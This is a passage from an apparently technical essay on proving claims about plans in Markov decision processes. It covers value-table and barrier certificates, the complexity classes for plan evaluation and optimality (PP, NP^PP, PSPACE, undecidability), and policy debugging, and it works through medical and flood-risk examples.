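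With an unlimited horizon, the equations can have false solutions. If the child digs forever, the true value is zero, because digging never builds a castle. But the equations also hold if the prover writes 0.9 for both states without a castle, because digging always leads to one of those two states. A certificate therefore has to rule out values that are supported only by each other. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed such certificates for any finite MDP, for both the probability of reaching a goal and the expected reward. They wrote a formally verified checker and used it to certify the reference results of a standard collection of test problems.

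### When part of the world is hidden

A table also works for a small POMDP if the policy needs little memory. The checker lists every pair of a hidden state and a state of the policy's memory. Littman and colleagues similarly build a joint chain from world states and plan steps. They observe that their results also apply to partly hidden worlds, because their plans need not use everything about the current state.

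In the pneumonia example, the illness is bacterial or fungal, and the doctor remembers no test result, a bacterial result or a fungal one, which makes six pairs of illness and memory. When the illness is bacterial, the value is 0.8 after a bacterial result, because the antibiotic works with that probability, and 0 after a fungal result, because the doctor gives the wrong drug. Before the test, the entry for a bacterial illness is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, and the entry for a fungal illness is the same. This matches the 72% found earlier by adding up successful runs. The doctor never sees the illness, but the checker can use it in these calculations because the model lists it.

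The proof of optimality is harder to extend to this case. Applying the inequality to the six pairs would compare the policy with an imaginary doctor who knows the illness, so it would give only the earlier rough upper bound of 0.8.

The size of the table also depends on how much the policy remembers. A doctor who gives a weekly test for a year and uses only the last two results needs at most a handful of memory states, while a doctor whose decisions depend on all 52 results may need up to 2^52.

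### Bounding risk with a function

Rivers, cars and many other systems vary continuously, so nobody can list their states in a table. A single function can sometimes replace the table if the claim is only that the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. Engineers call this function a barrier certificate. Its value is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most a small amount c in each step. If c is zero, the values along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence that never rises on average.

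Suppose a river floods a town when it rises 2 metres above normal. Suppose also that its deviation x from normal halves each day, and that the weather then adds a random change with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 metres. Let B(x) = x²/4, which equals 1 at the flood level. The expected value of x² the next day is x²/4 + 0.01, so the expected value of B is x²/16 + 0.0025. This exceeds today's B by at most c = 0.0025, whatever the river's level.

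To bound the risk of a flood over N days, we can stop the clock if the town floods. The expected value of B at the end is then at most B(start) + cN. Since B is never negative and is at least 1 in a flood, the probability of a flood is at most that expected value. For a river that starts at its normal level, the bound over 20 days is 0 + 0.0025 × 20 = 0.05. The checker needs one line of algebra to confirm this bound, even though the river has infinitely many possible levels.

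After 400 days the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, although a flood would still be very unlikely if the weather followed a normal distribution. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) reports the same weakness in experiments. A single function that does not change with time gave weak safety guarantees over long horizons and in unstable or higher-dimensional systems, such as a simple model of a steered car, despite heavy computation. Functions that change with time gave better guarantees.

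These certificates give up some accuracy to stay small. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that the usual conditions give a lower bound on the exact probability of safety. A full table would give the exact probability, but generally takes too much computation when a system has many variables. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, similar conditions are also necessary for guarantees that a system reaches a target and avoids danger. This makes it less likely that a true guarantee lacks such a certificate, but the certificate may still be long or hard to find.

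The functions are also closely related to value tables. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) considers properties that hold with probability 1, such as "if jobs keep arriving, the robot keeps returning to its charger". The certificate is a function that is never negative. While the robot is away from its charger, the function falls on average by at least a fixed amount whenever a job arrives, and does not rise on average at other times. If jobs kept arriving and the robot never went back, the function's average would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible.

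Abate and colleagues prove that a policy's value function can supply such a certificate. They choose a reward that the robot earns mainly at its charger, with later rewards counting for less, and subtract the policy's value from the largest possible total. The proof also requires a limit on the robot's average time to return to the charger. Many AI systems learn approximate value functions during training, so obtaining certificates this way may take little extra computation. However, an approximate value function can't serve as a proof until someone has checked the conditions in every relevant state. The experiments used a finite grid world, where the team could solve the Bellman equations directly. The theorem also does not give numerical bounds such as "at most a 1% risk".

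How a verifier checks the conditions depends on the function. For polynomials, it can use algebra. In the river example, today's value of B plus 0.0025, minus tomorrow's expected value, equals 3x²/16, which is never negative because it is a positive multiple of a square. Software can search for similar proofs with longer sums of squares, and the toolbox in *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) does this orders of magnitude faster than earlier programs. If the function is a neural network, the verifier can divide the state space into small cells and bound the function on each one. With ten intervals per variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and ten variables give 10 billion, although a good program uses larger cells where it can.

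Published examples are often small. *VeRecycle* (2025), which deals with certificates for systems that have changed, uses an example with two coordinates, in which someone spills water on the floor. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for four systems, including a noisy version of the chaotic, three-variable Lorenz system. In each case it certified a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the target safely, and every simulated run succeeded. This is a strong result for systems with so few variables, but a model of the tuberculosis programme or a hospital would need far more of them.

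### Forty yes-or-no variables

For the medical record with 40 yes-or-no entries, a value table would need one value per state at every step of the plan. That is about 1.1 trillion values per step, or almost 9 terabytes at eight bytes each. A year of weekly decisions would need about 57 trillion values, not counting the policy's memory. A large data centre could still handle this. If the record had 100 yes-or-no entries, a computer that checked a billion values a second would need about 40 trillion years for a single step.

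Checking a random sample of entries does not solve the problem, because a false table may violate the Bellman equation at only one entry. A short formula can sometimes replace the table. If each of 40 lamps works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all of them work is 0.9^40, which can be calculated without listing the trillion combinations of working and broken lamps. In a patient, however, a drug may affect the liver, the liver may affect the fever, and the fever may affect the next choice of drug. The probabilities then do not separate into independent factors, and a formula for the value may be as long as the table.

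## How hard is it to evaluate a given policy in a large, partly hidden world?

A table of values for the 40-entry medical record is too long to serve as a certificate, and a formula may be no shorter. Some other kind of short text might still work for every plan, but whether it could exist depends on how hard it is to evaluate a plan already written down.

In Littman and colleagues' version of the problem, the input is a compact model, a plan and a threshold θ. The checker must decide whether the plan reaches the goal with probability greater than θ, but does not have to find or improve the plan. The plan can have no more steps than the size of the model's description, a technical condition that lets one number measure the size of the whole problem. If the plan has no loops, this also limits its horizon, because every run ends after at most that many actions.

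They proved that this problem is PP-complete, which means that it belongs to PP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PP into it. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, proved the same for policies written as circuits, which are networks of and-, or- and not-gates. The circuit takes the current state, or the whole history of states, and outputs the next action. Small circuits can represent any calculation a computer can do in polynomial time, so the result covers almost any policy an agent could carry out. Liberatore's threshold applies to the expected total reward instead of the probability of success.

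### Turning a formula into a plan

Littman and colleagues prove that plan evaluation is as hard as any problem in PP. They start from the standard problem in that class, which is to decide whether most assignments satisfy a logical formula, and turn the formula into a small world and a one-step plan.

For example, the formula "x1, or both x2 and x3" can be turned into a world with a single action, called "evaluate". The action sets each of the bits x1, x2 and x3 to true or false with equal probability, independently, and nobody sees the result. It then computes whether the formula is true. The plan takes this action once and succeeds if the formula is true.

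There are eight equally likely outcomes. The formula is true in the four where x1 is true, and in the one where x1 is false but x2 and x3 are both true. The plan's value is therefore 5/8, which is more than 1/2 because most assignments satisfy the formula.

The model must also be short. Littman and colleagues write the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true, here "x1 or x2" and "x1 or x3". The model has seven yes-or-no variables, which are the three bits, one for each clause, one for the whole formula, and one that stops the action from working twice. Each variable needs one simple rule. For example, the variable for the first clause becomes true if x1 or x2 has just become true. An explicit model would list all 128 states. A formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses gives a model with 402 variables and 2^402 states, but its rules fit on a few pages.

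The same construction works for any formula with n variables. If s of the 2^n assignments satisfy the formula, the plan's value is s/2^n, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy it. A fast method for evaluating one-step plans would therefore solve every problem in PP quickly. All the difficulty comes from adding up the probabilities of the outcomes, because the plan involves no choices and only one step.

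Liberatore applies the same idea over several steps. His policy sets one bit at a time, and the final state earns a reward of 1 if the bits satisfy the formula. The expected reward is again s/2^n. Calculating it exactly is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, which, as far as anyone knows, is harder than finding one.

Plan evaluation is also no harder than PP. A computer can simulate the plan once, using random numbers for the outcomes, and accept if the simulated run succeeds. Its probability of accepting equals the plan's value, so it exceeds 1/2 exactly when the value does. For thresholds other than 1/2, Littman and colleagues add dummy branches that always accept or always reject. For the claim that the test-and-match policy for pneumonia cures more than 70% of patients, the computer simulates the policy with probability 5/7 and otherwise rejects without a simulation.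 It accepts with probability 5/7 times the policy's value, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when the value exceeds 0.7. The policy's true value is 0.72, so the computer accepts with probability about 0.514.

This procedure shows that the problem is in PP, but it is not a practical way to solve the problem. In a world with 100 random bits, the probability of accepting can exceed 1/2 by less than 10^−30, and no one could detect that difference by repeating the simulation.

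### Other models, plans and horizons

The difficulty depends on how the model is written, the form of the plan and the horizon. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues studied many of these combinations for finite horizons in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000). The problems in their earlier *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997) range from some that parallel computers can solve very quickly to some that need exponential memory, but they include finding policies as well as evaluating them.

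*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers policies with short descriptions in partly hidden worlds. In *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Rintanen considers agents that act indefinitely, such as autonomous robots, and judges a policy by its average reward per step.

The table below uses three more complexity classes. PL is a class inside P that contains the problem of evaluating ordinary plans in explicit models. NP^PP is like NP, except that the verifier can also get an instant answer to any PP problem, and coNP^PP is its counterpart for no-answers. A partially ordered plan lists some steps but leaves part of their order open, so its value may mean the value of the best order, the value of the worst order, or the average over all orders.

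| Model | Plan | Horizon | Difficulty of evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Fixed sequence, or branching plan without loops | Polynomial | PL-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Explicit | Looping plan | Unlimited | PL-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Explicit | Policy judged by average reward, state visible | Unlimited | Polynomial time | Rintanen |
| Explicit | Partially ordered, best order | Polynomial | NP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
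| Explicit | Partially ordered, worst order | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Explicit | Partially ordered, average order | Polynomial | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Explicit, partly hidden | Short policy that may use the whole history | Polynomial | PP-complete | *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* |
| Compact | Fixed sequence, or branching plan without loops | Polynomial | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
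| Compact | Circuit that reads the state or the history | Polynomial | PP-complete | Liberatore |
| Compact | Partially ordered, best order | Polynomial | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact | Partially ordered, worst order | Polynomial | coNP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact | Partially ordered, average order | Polynomial | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact | Looping plan | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |
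| Compact | Short policy judged by average reward | Unlimited | At least as hard as PSPACE, at most exponential time | Rintanen |

Evaluating an ordinary plan takes polynomial time in an explicit model only because the input is already so long. Liberatore calls this length an artificial blow-up. In his example, a world with ten coins and ten actions that each toss one coin takes about 10.5 million numbers to describe explicitly.

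Looping plans in compact models are harder to evaluate because a single run may be too long to write down. Littman and colleagues prove this with a deterministic world whose variables hold a computer's memory and whose only action carries out the computer's next step. The plan repeats this action until the computer accepts its input. The plan's value is either 0 or 1, but finding out which may require following the computer for exponentially many steps. Rintanen uses a similar world for average rewards, in which the agent earns a reward at every step unless the computer has rejected its input. The model has one action, so there is only one policy to evaluate. With a polynomial horizon, by contrast, each run is short and easy to check, and the difficulty comes from the number of runs.

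### What short certificates for plans would imply

If every true claim of the form "this plan's value is greater than θ" had a short certificate that one fast verifier could check, we could use the same verifier to confirm that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Nobody knows a way to give every true claim of that second kind a short proof.

Take a formula with n variables and build the same one-step world as before, but let the plan succeed when the assignment makes the formula false. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the plan always succeeds and its value is 1. If at least one assignment satisfies it, the plan fails with a probability of at least 2^−n, so its value is at most 1 − 2^−n. The value is therefore greater than 1 − 2^−n exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. This threshold takes only about n binary digits to write down, so the claim that the value exceeds it is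 short, and a short certificate for that claim would be a short proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

A computer can quickly translate every coNP problem into a question of this kind, so all of coNP would lie inside NP. Swapping yes and no answers shows that NP would also lie inside coNP. The two classes would therefore be equal, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP.

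PP-completeness leads to the same conclusion more directly. If plan evaluation were in NP, all of PP would be too, including coNP. Short certificates for plans could then confirm that a majority of assignments satisfy a formula, which seems to require much more information than proving a formula unsatisfiable. Littman and colleagues note that the whole polynomial hierarchy lies inside NP^PP. A verifier with instant answers to questions about the values of plans could therefore check certificates for problems at every level of the hierarchy.

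Therefore, no scheme provides short certificates for all true claims of this kind unless the hierarchy collapses. Some true claims in every world may still have them. Long certificates also remain possible, since a list of all 2^n outcomes would settle the value of any one-step plan.

### One bad future

A single failing input proves that a program is faulty. The closest equivalent for a plan is a run that ends in disaster. For example, a policy might make weekly decisions for a year about a patient whose record has 40 yes-or-no entries. Writing down the record after each week takes 52 × 40 = 2,080 yes-or-no values, which fit on a page. If the run ends in liver failure, a verifier can check that the policy would have taken the listed actions and that every change in the record has a probability above zero. The page is a short certificate that the policy can lead to liver failure.

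"No run ends in liver failure" is much harder to confirm. There are 2^2,080 conceivable runs, a number with 627 digits, and even if the verifier has seen no bad run, there could still be one among the rest. In general, such a claim has no short certificate unless NP equals coNP, because the world in which a plan fails when a formula is true can be changed so that a disaster happens when the formula is true. A particular policy may still have a simple proof of safety, as the plain antibiotic does in the pneumonia example.

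Most claims about plans concern the probability of a bad outcome, and a single run may prove very little about that. Suppose the policy responds to one of two equally likely test results each week for a year, so all 2^52 sequences of results are equally likely. One sequence that ends in liver failure shows only that the risk is at least one in 4.5 quadrillion. To refute a claim that the risk is below one in a thousand, a critic would need about 4.5 trillion such sequences.

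Sometimes one run is enough to show that a policy breaks a limit on risk. In the pneumonia example, the probability that a patient has a fungal infection and the test-and-match policy gives them the antifungal is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. One in a hundred of these patients suffers liver failure, so this run alone has probability 0.0036, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 0.001. One run suffices here because the model is small and a few runs account for most of the probability.

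In large models, certifying that a plan's value is too low is as hard as certifying that it is high. The probability of success is at most 1/2 exactly when the probability of failure is at least 1/2. By swapping success and failure, and moving the threshold slightly to handle ties, a verifier could use certificates of low value as certificates of high value. So unless the hierarchy collapses, neither a plan's supporters nor its critics can always prove their case with a short certificate. A critic of a program is in a better position, at least if the program is supposed to work on every input.

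The sand-castle world shows how the certificate depends on the question. Littman and colleagues give a partially ordered plan with three digs and two attempts to erect the castle, where each attempt must follow at least two digs. "Dig, dig, dig, erect, erect" succeeds with probability 0.65625, and "dig, dig, erect, dig, erect" with probability 0.671875. Twice as many of the permitted orderings produce the first sequence as the second, so the average over all of them is about 0.6615.

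Now take a threshold of 0.66. The better sequence is a certificate that some order exceeds it, and the worse sequence refutes the claim that every order does. Neither sequence shows whether the average exceeds 0.66, because that depends on how many orders produce each one. This is why the table lists these questions as NP-complete, coNP-complete and PP-complete, respectively, for explicit models. In a compact model, even the better sequence would not be enough to certify the first claim, because a weak verifier cannot in general compute the value of a single sequence.

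One bad future matters more if someone hostile can choose it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) studies worlds in which an adversary picks the unknown starting state. A security plan that leaves one window open would probably stop a burglar who picks a window at random, but not one who knows which window is open. In these worlds, a claim about a plan has to hold for every starting state, and a single bad one refutes it, provided that the verifier can evaluate the plan from that state.

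### Hard cases and narrow margins

PP-completeness describes the worst case, and some plans are much easier to evaluate. For the formula "x1, or both x2 and x3", the plan's value can be found without listing all eight outcomes. With probability 1/2, x1 is true and the plan succeeds. If x1 is false, the plan succeeds only when x2 and x3 are both true, which has probability 1/4. The plan's value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and this short calculation is a certificate. The method works for a formula of any length in which each variable appears only once, because separate parts of the formula are then independent.

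Multiplying the probabilities of a formula's clauses can give the wrong answer when the clauses share variables. If each variable is set by a fair coin flip, "x1 or x2" and "x1 or x3" are each true with probability 3/4. The probability that both are true is 5/8, but multiplying gives 9/16 because it treats the clauses as independent when both depend on x1. With a hundred variables and three hundred clauses, nearly every clause may share variables with others, and no known general method corrects for all these connections without exponential work on some formulas. Plans for patients or cities have similar connections, but they may also have much more regularity than the hardest formulas.

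Some evidence suggests that typical cases are easier. Many large NP problems are easy in practice, and Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems. They take this as a hint that methods that work well on NP problems might also work on PP problems. However, a random formula is not much like a plan that a person has designed, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often real plans are hard to evaluate.

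Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, under the usual conjectures, no fast algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for every POMDP. They add that existing algorithms are both fast and accurate on many POMDPs, though without a guarantee. Similarly, hardness results for evaluating a policy don't rule out fast, accurate evaluation in many cases.

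The result also concerns exact thresholds. Suppose a formula has 100 variables. If exactly half of the assignments satisfy it, the plan's value is 1/2 and the claim "greater than 1/2" is false. If one more assignment satisfies it, the value rises by about 8 × 10^−31 and the claim is true. An evaluator that solves the PP-complete problem must tell these cases apart, but the difference is too small to matter to a patient. A hospital also couldn't measure the accuracy of its blood test to thirty decimal places, so the exact answer wouldn't be useful for real patients. Trial runs can estimate the value within a margin, which is a different and often much easier problem.

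The proof about unsatisfiable formulas relies on the same precision, since it depends on distinguishing a risk of 2^−100 from no risk. A doctor can ignore such a risk if it is truly random. The exact version of the claim matters more when an adversary chooses the outcome, or when the model assigns a tiny probability to something that is in fact fairly common.

### What hidden states add

Evaluation is PP-complete even when nothing is hidden. In the one-step world, hiding the three bits makes no difference because the plan has ended by the time anyone could see them. Liberatore's policy operates in a world whose state is always visible. The results of Littman and colleagues hold whether or not the agent can see everything.

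Errors in observation also make little difference to the formal problem. Lusena and colleagues note that any POMDP with random observations has an equivalent, only polynomially larger, in which each state always produces the same observation. For the pneumonia patient, the hidden state would record both which illness he has and whether the blood test will be wrong, so it would determine the test result.

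Hidden states change which kinds of policy are worth considering. Lusena and colleagues distinguish stationary policies, which depend only on the current observation, from time-dependent policies, which also use the number of steps so far, and history-dependent policies, which may use every observation so far. An agent that can see the state can choose well without remembering how it got there. But if the state is hidden, as a patient's illness can be, last month's test result may still be evidence about it, so a good policy may need the whole record.

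A policy that uses a long record can be hard to evaluate even in a tiny explicit model. For example, suppose a world has three states, called heads, tails and goal. The action "flip" leads to heads or tails with equal probability, and the action "claim" leads to the goal. A policy flips n times, applies a formula with n variables to the record of heads and tails, claims if the formula is true, and otherwise stops. It reaches the goal with probability s/2^n, where s is the number of satisfying assignments. Deciding whether this probability exceeds 1/2 is again the majority problem.

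Nobody would use this policy, because claiming at once always succeeds. If all states are visible, an evaluator can require policies to ignore the past without losing anything of value, but in a partly hidden world this requirement may rule out every good policy. That is why it matters in practice that *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that evaluating a short policy for a POMDP is PP-complete. The length of a policy's description is a poor guide to how many histories the policy distinguishes.

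A policy written as a table with one row for every possible history is easy to evaluate relative to the length of the input, but such a table is usually far too long. In some partly hidden worlds, an agent can remember much less than its full history and still act optimally. Lusena and colleagues mention a well-known maze in which a single bit of memory is enough.

Other hidden worlds may have no good policy that anyone can write down in usable form. According to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, optimal policies for POMDPs most likely cannot always be carried out efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. The prover might then know the best action at each point but have no short policy to give the verifier. Liberatore proves that optimal policies can also be too long in compact models with visible states, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

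Hidden states also affect what people can learn by carrying out a plan. A simulation stores the hidden state, so people can check whether a run reached its goal. In the real world, whether a plan reached its goal may depend on something nobody sees. In an invented example, a drug is meant to clear a dormant infection in patients who feel well before and after treatment, and the only follow-up test is 90% accurate whether or not the infection remains. If the drug clears 80% of infections, the test will indicate success in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of patients.

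If 74% of treated patients test as cured, a doctor who knows that the test is right 9 times in 10 can work out that 80% were actually cured. If the test is right 19 times in 20, the same 74% implies a cure rate of only about 77%. Testing more patients would make the 74% more precise but would not show how accurate the test is. The doctor may also never find out whether the treatment worked for a particular patient. The problem is worse for policies that depend on long histories. *Statistical Tractability Of Off-policy Evaluation Of History-dependent Policies In Pomdps* proves that, in several settings, evaluating such policies from data gathered under another policy is hard without first building a model, however much computing power is available.

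## How hard is it to show that no better plan exists?

To evaluate a policy, a checker has to consider every future the policy might lead to. Showing that it is the best one available also requires ruling out every other policy. Littman and colleagues study this as the plan existence problem: given a model, a threshold θ and a limit on plan size, decide whether any plan within the limit has a value greater than θ. A plan with value v is optimal exactly when the answer for θ = v is no.

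### Two hundred illnesses and one prescription

It can be hard to show that no better plan exists even when each plan is easy to evaluate. Suppose that a patient has one of 200 equally likely illnesses and nobody can tell which. The doctor must write a prescription in advance by settling 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to give a certain drug. Each illness is cured by any one of three particular answers. (The example is invented, but its structure comes from a proof by Littman and colleagues.) A checker can evaluate a prescription by counting the illnesses it cures, so one that cures 199 of them has a value of 0.995.

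A better prescription would have to cure all 200. One exists exactly when some assignment to 50 variables satisfies a formula with 200 clauses. Such a prescription would itself be a short certificate that it cures every illness. But nobody knows a form of short certificate that would always show that none of the 2^50 prescriptions works, and the same is true for unsatisfiable formulas in general. Modern software would settle a formula of this size quickly, but the worst cases get much harder as the numbers of variables and clauses grow. In explicit models, deciding whether a plan of limited size beats a threshold is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether none does is coNP-complete.

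If the doctor could see the illness, he could choose a treatment for each illness separately, and the difficulty would disappear. According to Littman and colleagues, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that plan existence is P-complete for explicit MDPs with a polynomial horizon and no limit on the policy's size. A computer can therefore solve it in polynomial time, though parallel computers probably can't speed it up much. The checker can work out the best value himself, without a prover. A limit on the policy's size makes the problem harder because it can force the planner to take the same action in different states.

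### Compact models and long histories

In a compact model, the checker faces many alternatives and cannot easily evaluate any of them. Consider the formula "x1, or both x2 and x3" again, but suppose the planner chooses x2 while chance sets x1 and x3. The formula is true with probability 3/4 if the planner makes x2 true, and 1/2 if the planner makes it false. A checker can confirm that 3/4 is the best possible value by comparing these two plans. But with 50 chosen variables and 100 random ones, there are 2^50 plans, and the value of each is an average over 2^100 outcomes.

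Littman and colleagues prove that plan existence in compact models is NP^PP-complete for loop-free plans of limited size. A better plan is therefore a certificate only for a checker that can get instant answers to PP problems. Deciding whether no better plan exists is coNP^PP-complete, so even that checker would have no short certificate in general that a plan can't be improved, unless NP^PP equals coNP^PP.

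Comparing a plan with the alternatives is sometimes no harder than evaluating it. For looping plans in compact models, evaluating a given plan and deciding whether a good enough plan exists are both PSPACE-complete, because a computer with enough memory to evaluate one plan can also try all the others in turn.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that plan existence is PSPACE-complete for explicit POMDPs with a polynomial horizon, if the policy may depend on the whole history. Such a policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, as a chess strategy must for every sequence of the opponent's moves. The complement of a PSPACE-complete problem is also PSPACE-complete, so neither the claim that a better policy exists nor the claim that none does has short certificates in general, unless NP equals PSPACE.

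For compact MDPs with no limit on the horizon or the size of the policy, the problem is EXP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. EXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. Short certificates remain theoretically possible because nobody has proved that NP differs from EXP.

### Plans of unlimited length

When plans can be arbitrarily long and the state is hidden, no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. As the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains, a world with finitely many states still has infinitely many probability distributions over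 those states, so an agent may have to search through infinitely many plans.

The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random among a few states in response to each letter they read. If the letters are actions, a word is a plan carried out without observing the results. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2025) shows that seven states are enough to make the problem undecidable.

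Rote starts from a puzzle, the Post correspondence problem. The player gets a list of word pairs and must put some of them in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the first words spell the same string as the second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking one of each in that order gives "aba" both times. No algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists, even for lists of only five pairs. Rote turns each pair into an action and reads the two strings, v and w, as decimal fractions 0.v and 0.w. The construction rests on the quantity

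10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This is positive if the strings are equal and negative if they are not. After some further steps, the success probability of a plan exceeds the threshold exactly when the plan solves the puzzle.

The theorem also rules out certificates for the claim that no plan beats the threshold. Suppose such certificates existed, of any finite length, and a program could check each one in finite time. A computer could then alternate between two searches, one calculating the value of every plan, shortest first, and the other testing every string of symbols to see whether it was a valid certificate. It would eventually find either a plan that beat the threshold or a certificate that none did, so it would always get an answer, which contradicts the theorem. This conclusion needs no unproved conjecture, and it applies to a checker with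 unlimited time as well as to a weak one.

The same is true of claims that a particular plan is optimal. We can add to the model an opening move that reaches the goal with probability exactly equal to the threshold and then ends the run. The plan that makes this move is easy to evaluate, but it is optimal only if no other plan beats the threshold. Therefore, no scheme can certify every optimal plan.

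The argument requires that every candidate plan is finite and that a computer can calculate its value exactly. Both conditions hold in Rote's version if the probabilities are fractions, whether a plan must exceed the threshold or only reach it. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) uses a different version, which asks whether the lowest achievable expected total is at most τ. The best policy may then need unlimited memory, and a search through finite policies could get ever closer to τ without reaching it. This version is also undecidable, so yes-answers and no-answers cannot both have certificates, but undecidability alone does not show which kind of answer lacks them.

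The problem is hard even when the margin is wide. Chatterjee and Chmelík's *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* describes a version where we are guaranteed that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01. No algorithm can always tell which is the case.

The undecidability results depend on an unlimited horizon. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* gives two conditions, an infinite or indefinite horizon and only probabilistic information about the state. The tuberculosis programme has 60 monthly steps, so it does not meet the first condition. Four options each month give about 10^36 fixed sequences of actions, far too many to try but still finite.

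Discounting later rewards has a similar effect. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and each reward counts 1% less than the one before. All the steps after the first 1,000 then add at most 0.0043 to a total that could reach 100, so a checker who accepts that margin can ignore them. The exact question remains undecidable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* also lists near-optimal solutions to discounted problems as undecidable, but this cannot be right for a fixed margin of error if the rewards are bounded. Lusena and colleagues note that exact algorithms for infinite horizons can stop once their policy is within a chosen distance of the optimum, and that this condition can be checked.

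### Optimal policies that are too long to write down

A prover might know the best action in every situation and still be unable to give the verifier a short description of the policy. Liberatore proves this for some compact MDPs with a game about logical formulas. The game starts by generating a random formula with n variables, one symbol at a time. The agent then bets on whether some assignment satisfies it. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) if an assignment drawn at random after the bet satisfies the formula, and 1 otherwise.

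With three variables and one satisfying assignment out of eight, a bet on "satisfiable" is worth 1/8 × 16 + 7/8 × 1 = 2.875 on average. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the bet is worth 1. The optimal policy therefore bets on "satisfiable" exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A short description of this policy that a computer could apply quickly would give a fast test of satisfiability for every formula with n variables. If such descriptions always existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

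The length of a policy is a separate matter from how hard it is to find. Liberatore points out that the answer to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is a single bit, although no algorithm can always find it. Similarly, an optimal policy may be very short even where finding it is undecidable. The prover could then state the policy but have no way to certify that it is the best.

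Liberatore's result concerns exactly optimal policies, but in this game the trivial policy of always betting on "unsatisfiable" does almost as well. The formulas have (2n)³ clauses, or 8,000 for ten variables. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the chance that any of the 1,024 assignments satisfies all 8,000 clauses is below 10^−460. The trivial policy falls short of the optimum by less than that.

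### Nearly optimal policies

In other worlds, even a nearly optimal policy is hard to find. Lusena and colleagues define an ε-approximation as a polynomial-time algorithm that, for every POMDP, returns a policy whose value is at least 1 − ε times the best value among policies of the same type. With ε = 0.9, the algorithm only has to guarantee a tenth of that best value. The table shows what would follow if such algorithms existed. All rows except the last concern explicit models, and a finite horizon has as many steps as the model has states.

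| What the agent sees | What its action may depend on | Horizon | What a fast algorithm with this guarantee would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the state | Current observation | Finite or infinite | P = NP |
| Part of the state | Current observation and time | Finite | P = NP |
| Part of the state | All observations so far | Finite | P = PSPACE |
| Nothing | Time | Finite | P = NP |
| Part of the state | Current observation and time | Infinite, without discounting | Impossible, even for a slow algorithm |
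| The whole state, compact model | Current state | Finite | Impossible (for a guarantee within a fixed amount of the best value) |

A weak guarantee can be as hard to provide as a strong one. Suppose that actions can bring gains or losses, and we want to know whether any policy that depends only on the current observation has positive expected value. This problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that guaranteed at least 1% of the best value would have to return such a policy whenever one existed. We could then solve the problem by evaluating the returned policy, which is easy in an explicit model.

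These theorems show that an overseer can't count on quickly finding a nearly optimal policy of his own to compare with the prover's. They don't directly rule out a prover certifying a policy as nearly optimal, because they are about algorithms that work without help. Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to guarantee both speed and quality.

### Refuting optimality with one better plan

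It is much easier to show that a policy is not optimal, because one better alternative is enough. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to test policies learned by neural networks. It defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. Earlier methods looked for situations in which a policy fails, but a failure that no policy could have avoided is not evidence of a fault in the policy being tested.

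Deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as optimal planning, so the team uses tests that confirm some bugs and miss others. Suppose a policy reaches its goal at a cost of 12. A proof that every plan costs at least 7 does not show that 12 is too much, because the cheapest plan may cost exactly 12. A plan that costs 10 proves that the policy wastes at least 2. The team proves that bounds on the best value can confirm a bug only by supplying a better solution. Comparing the state with other states does not remove this requirement.

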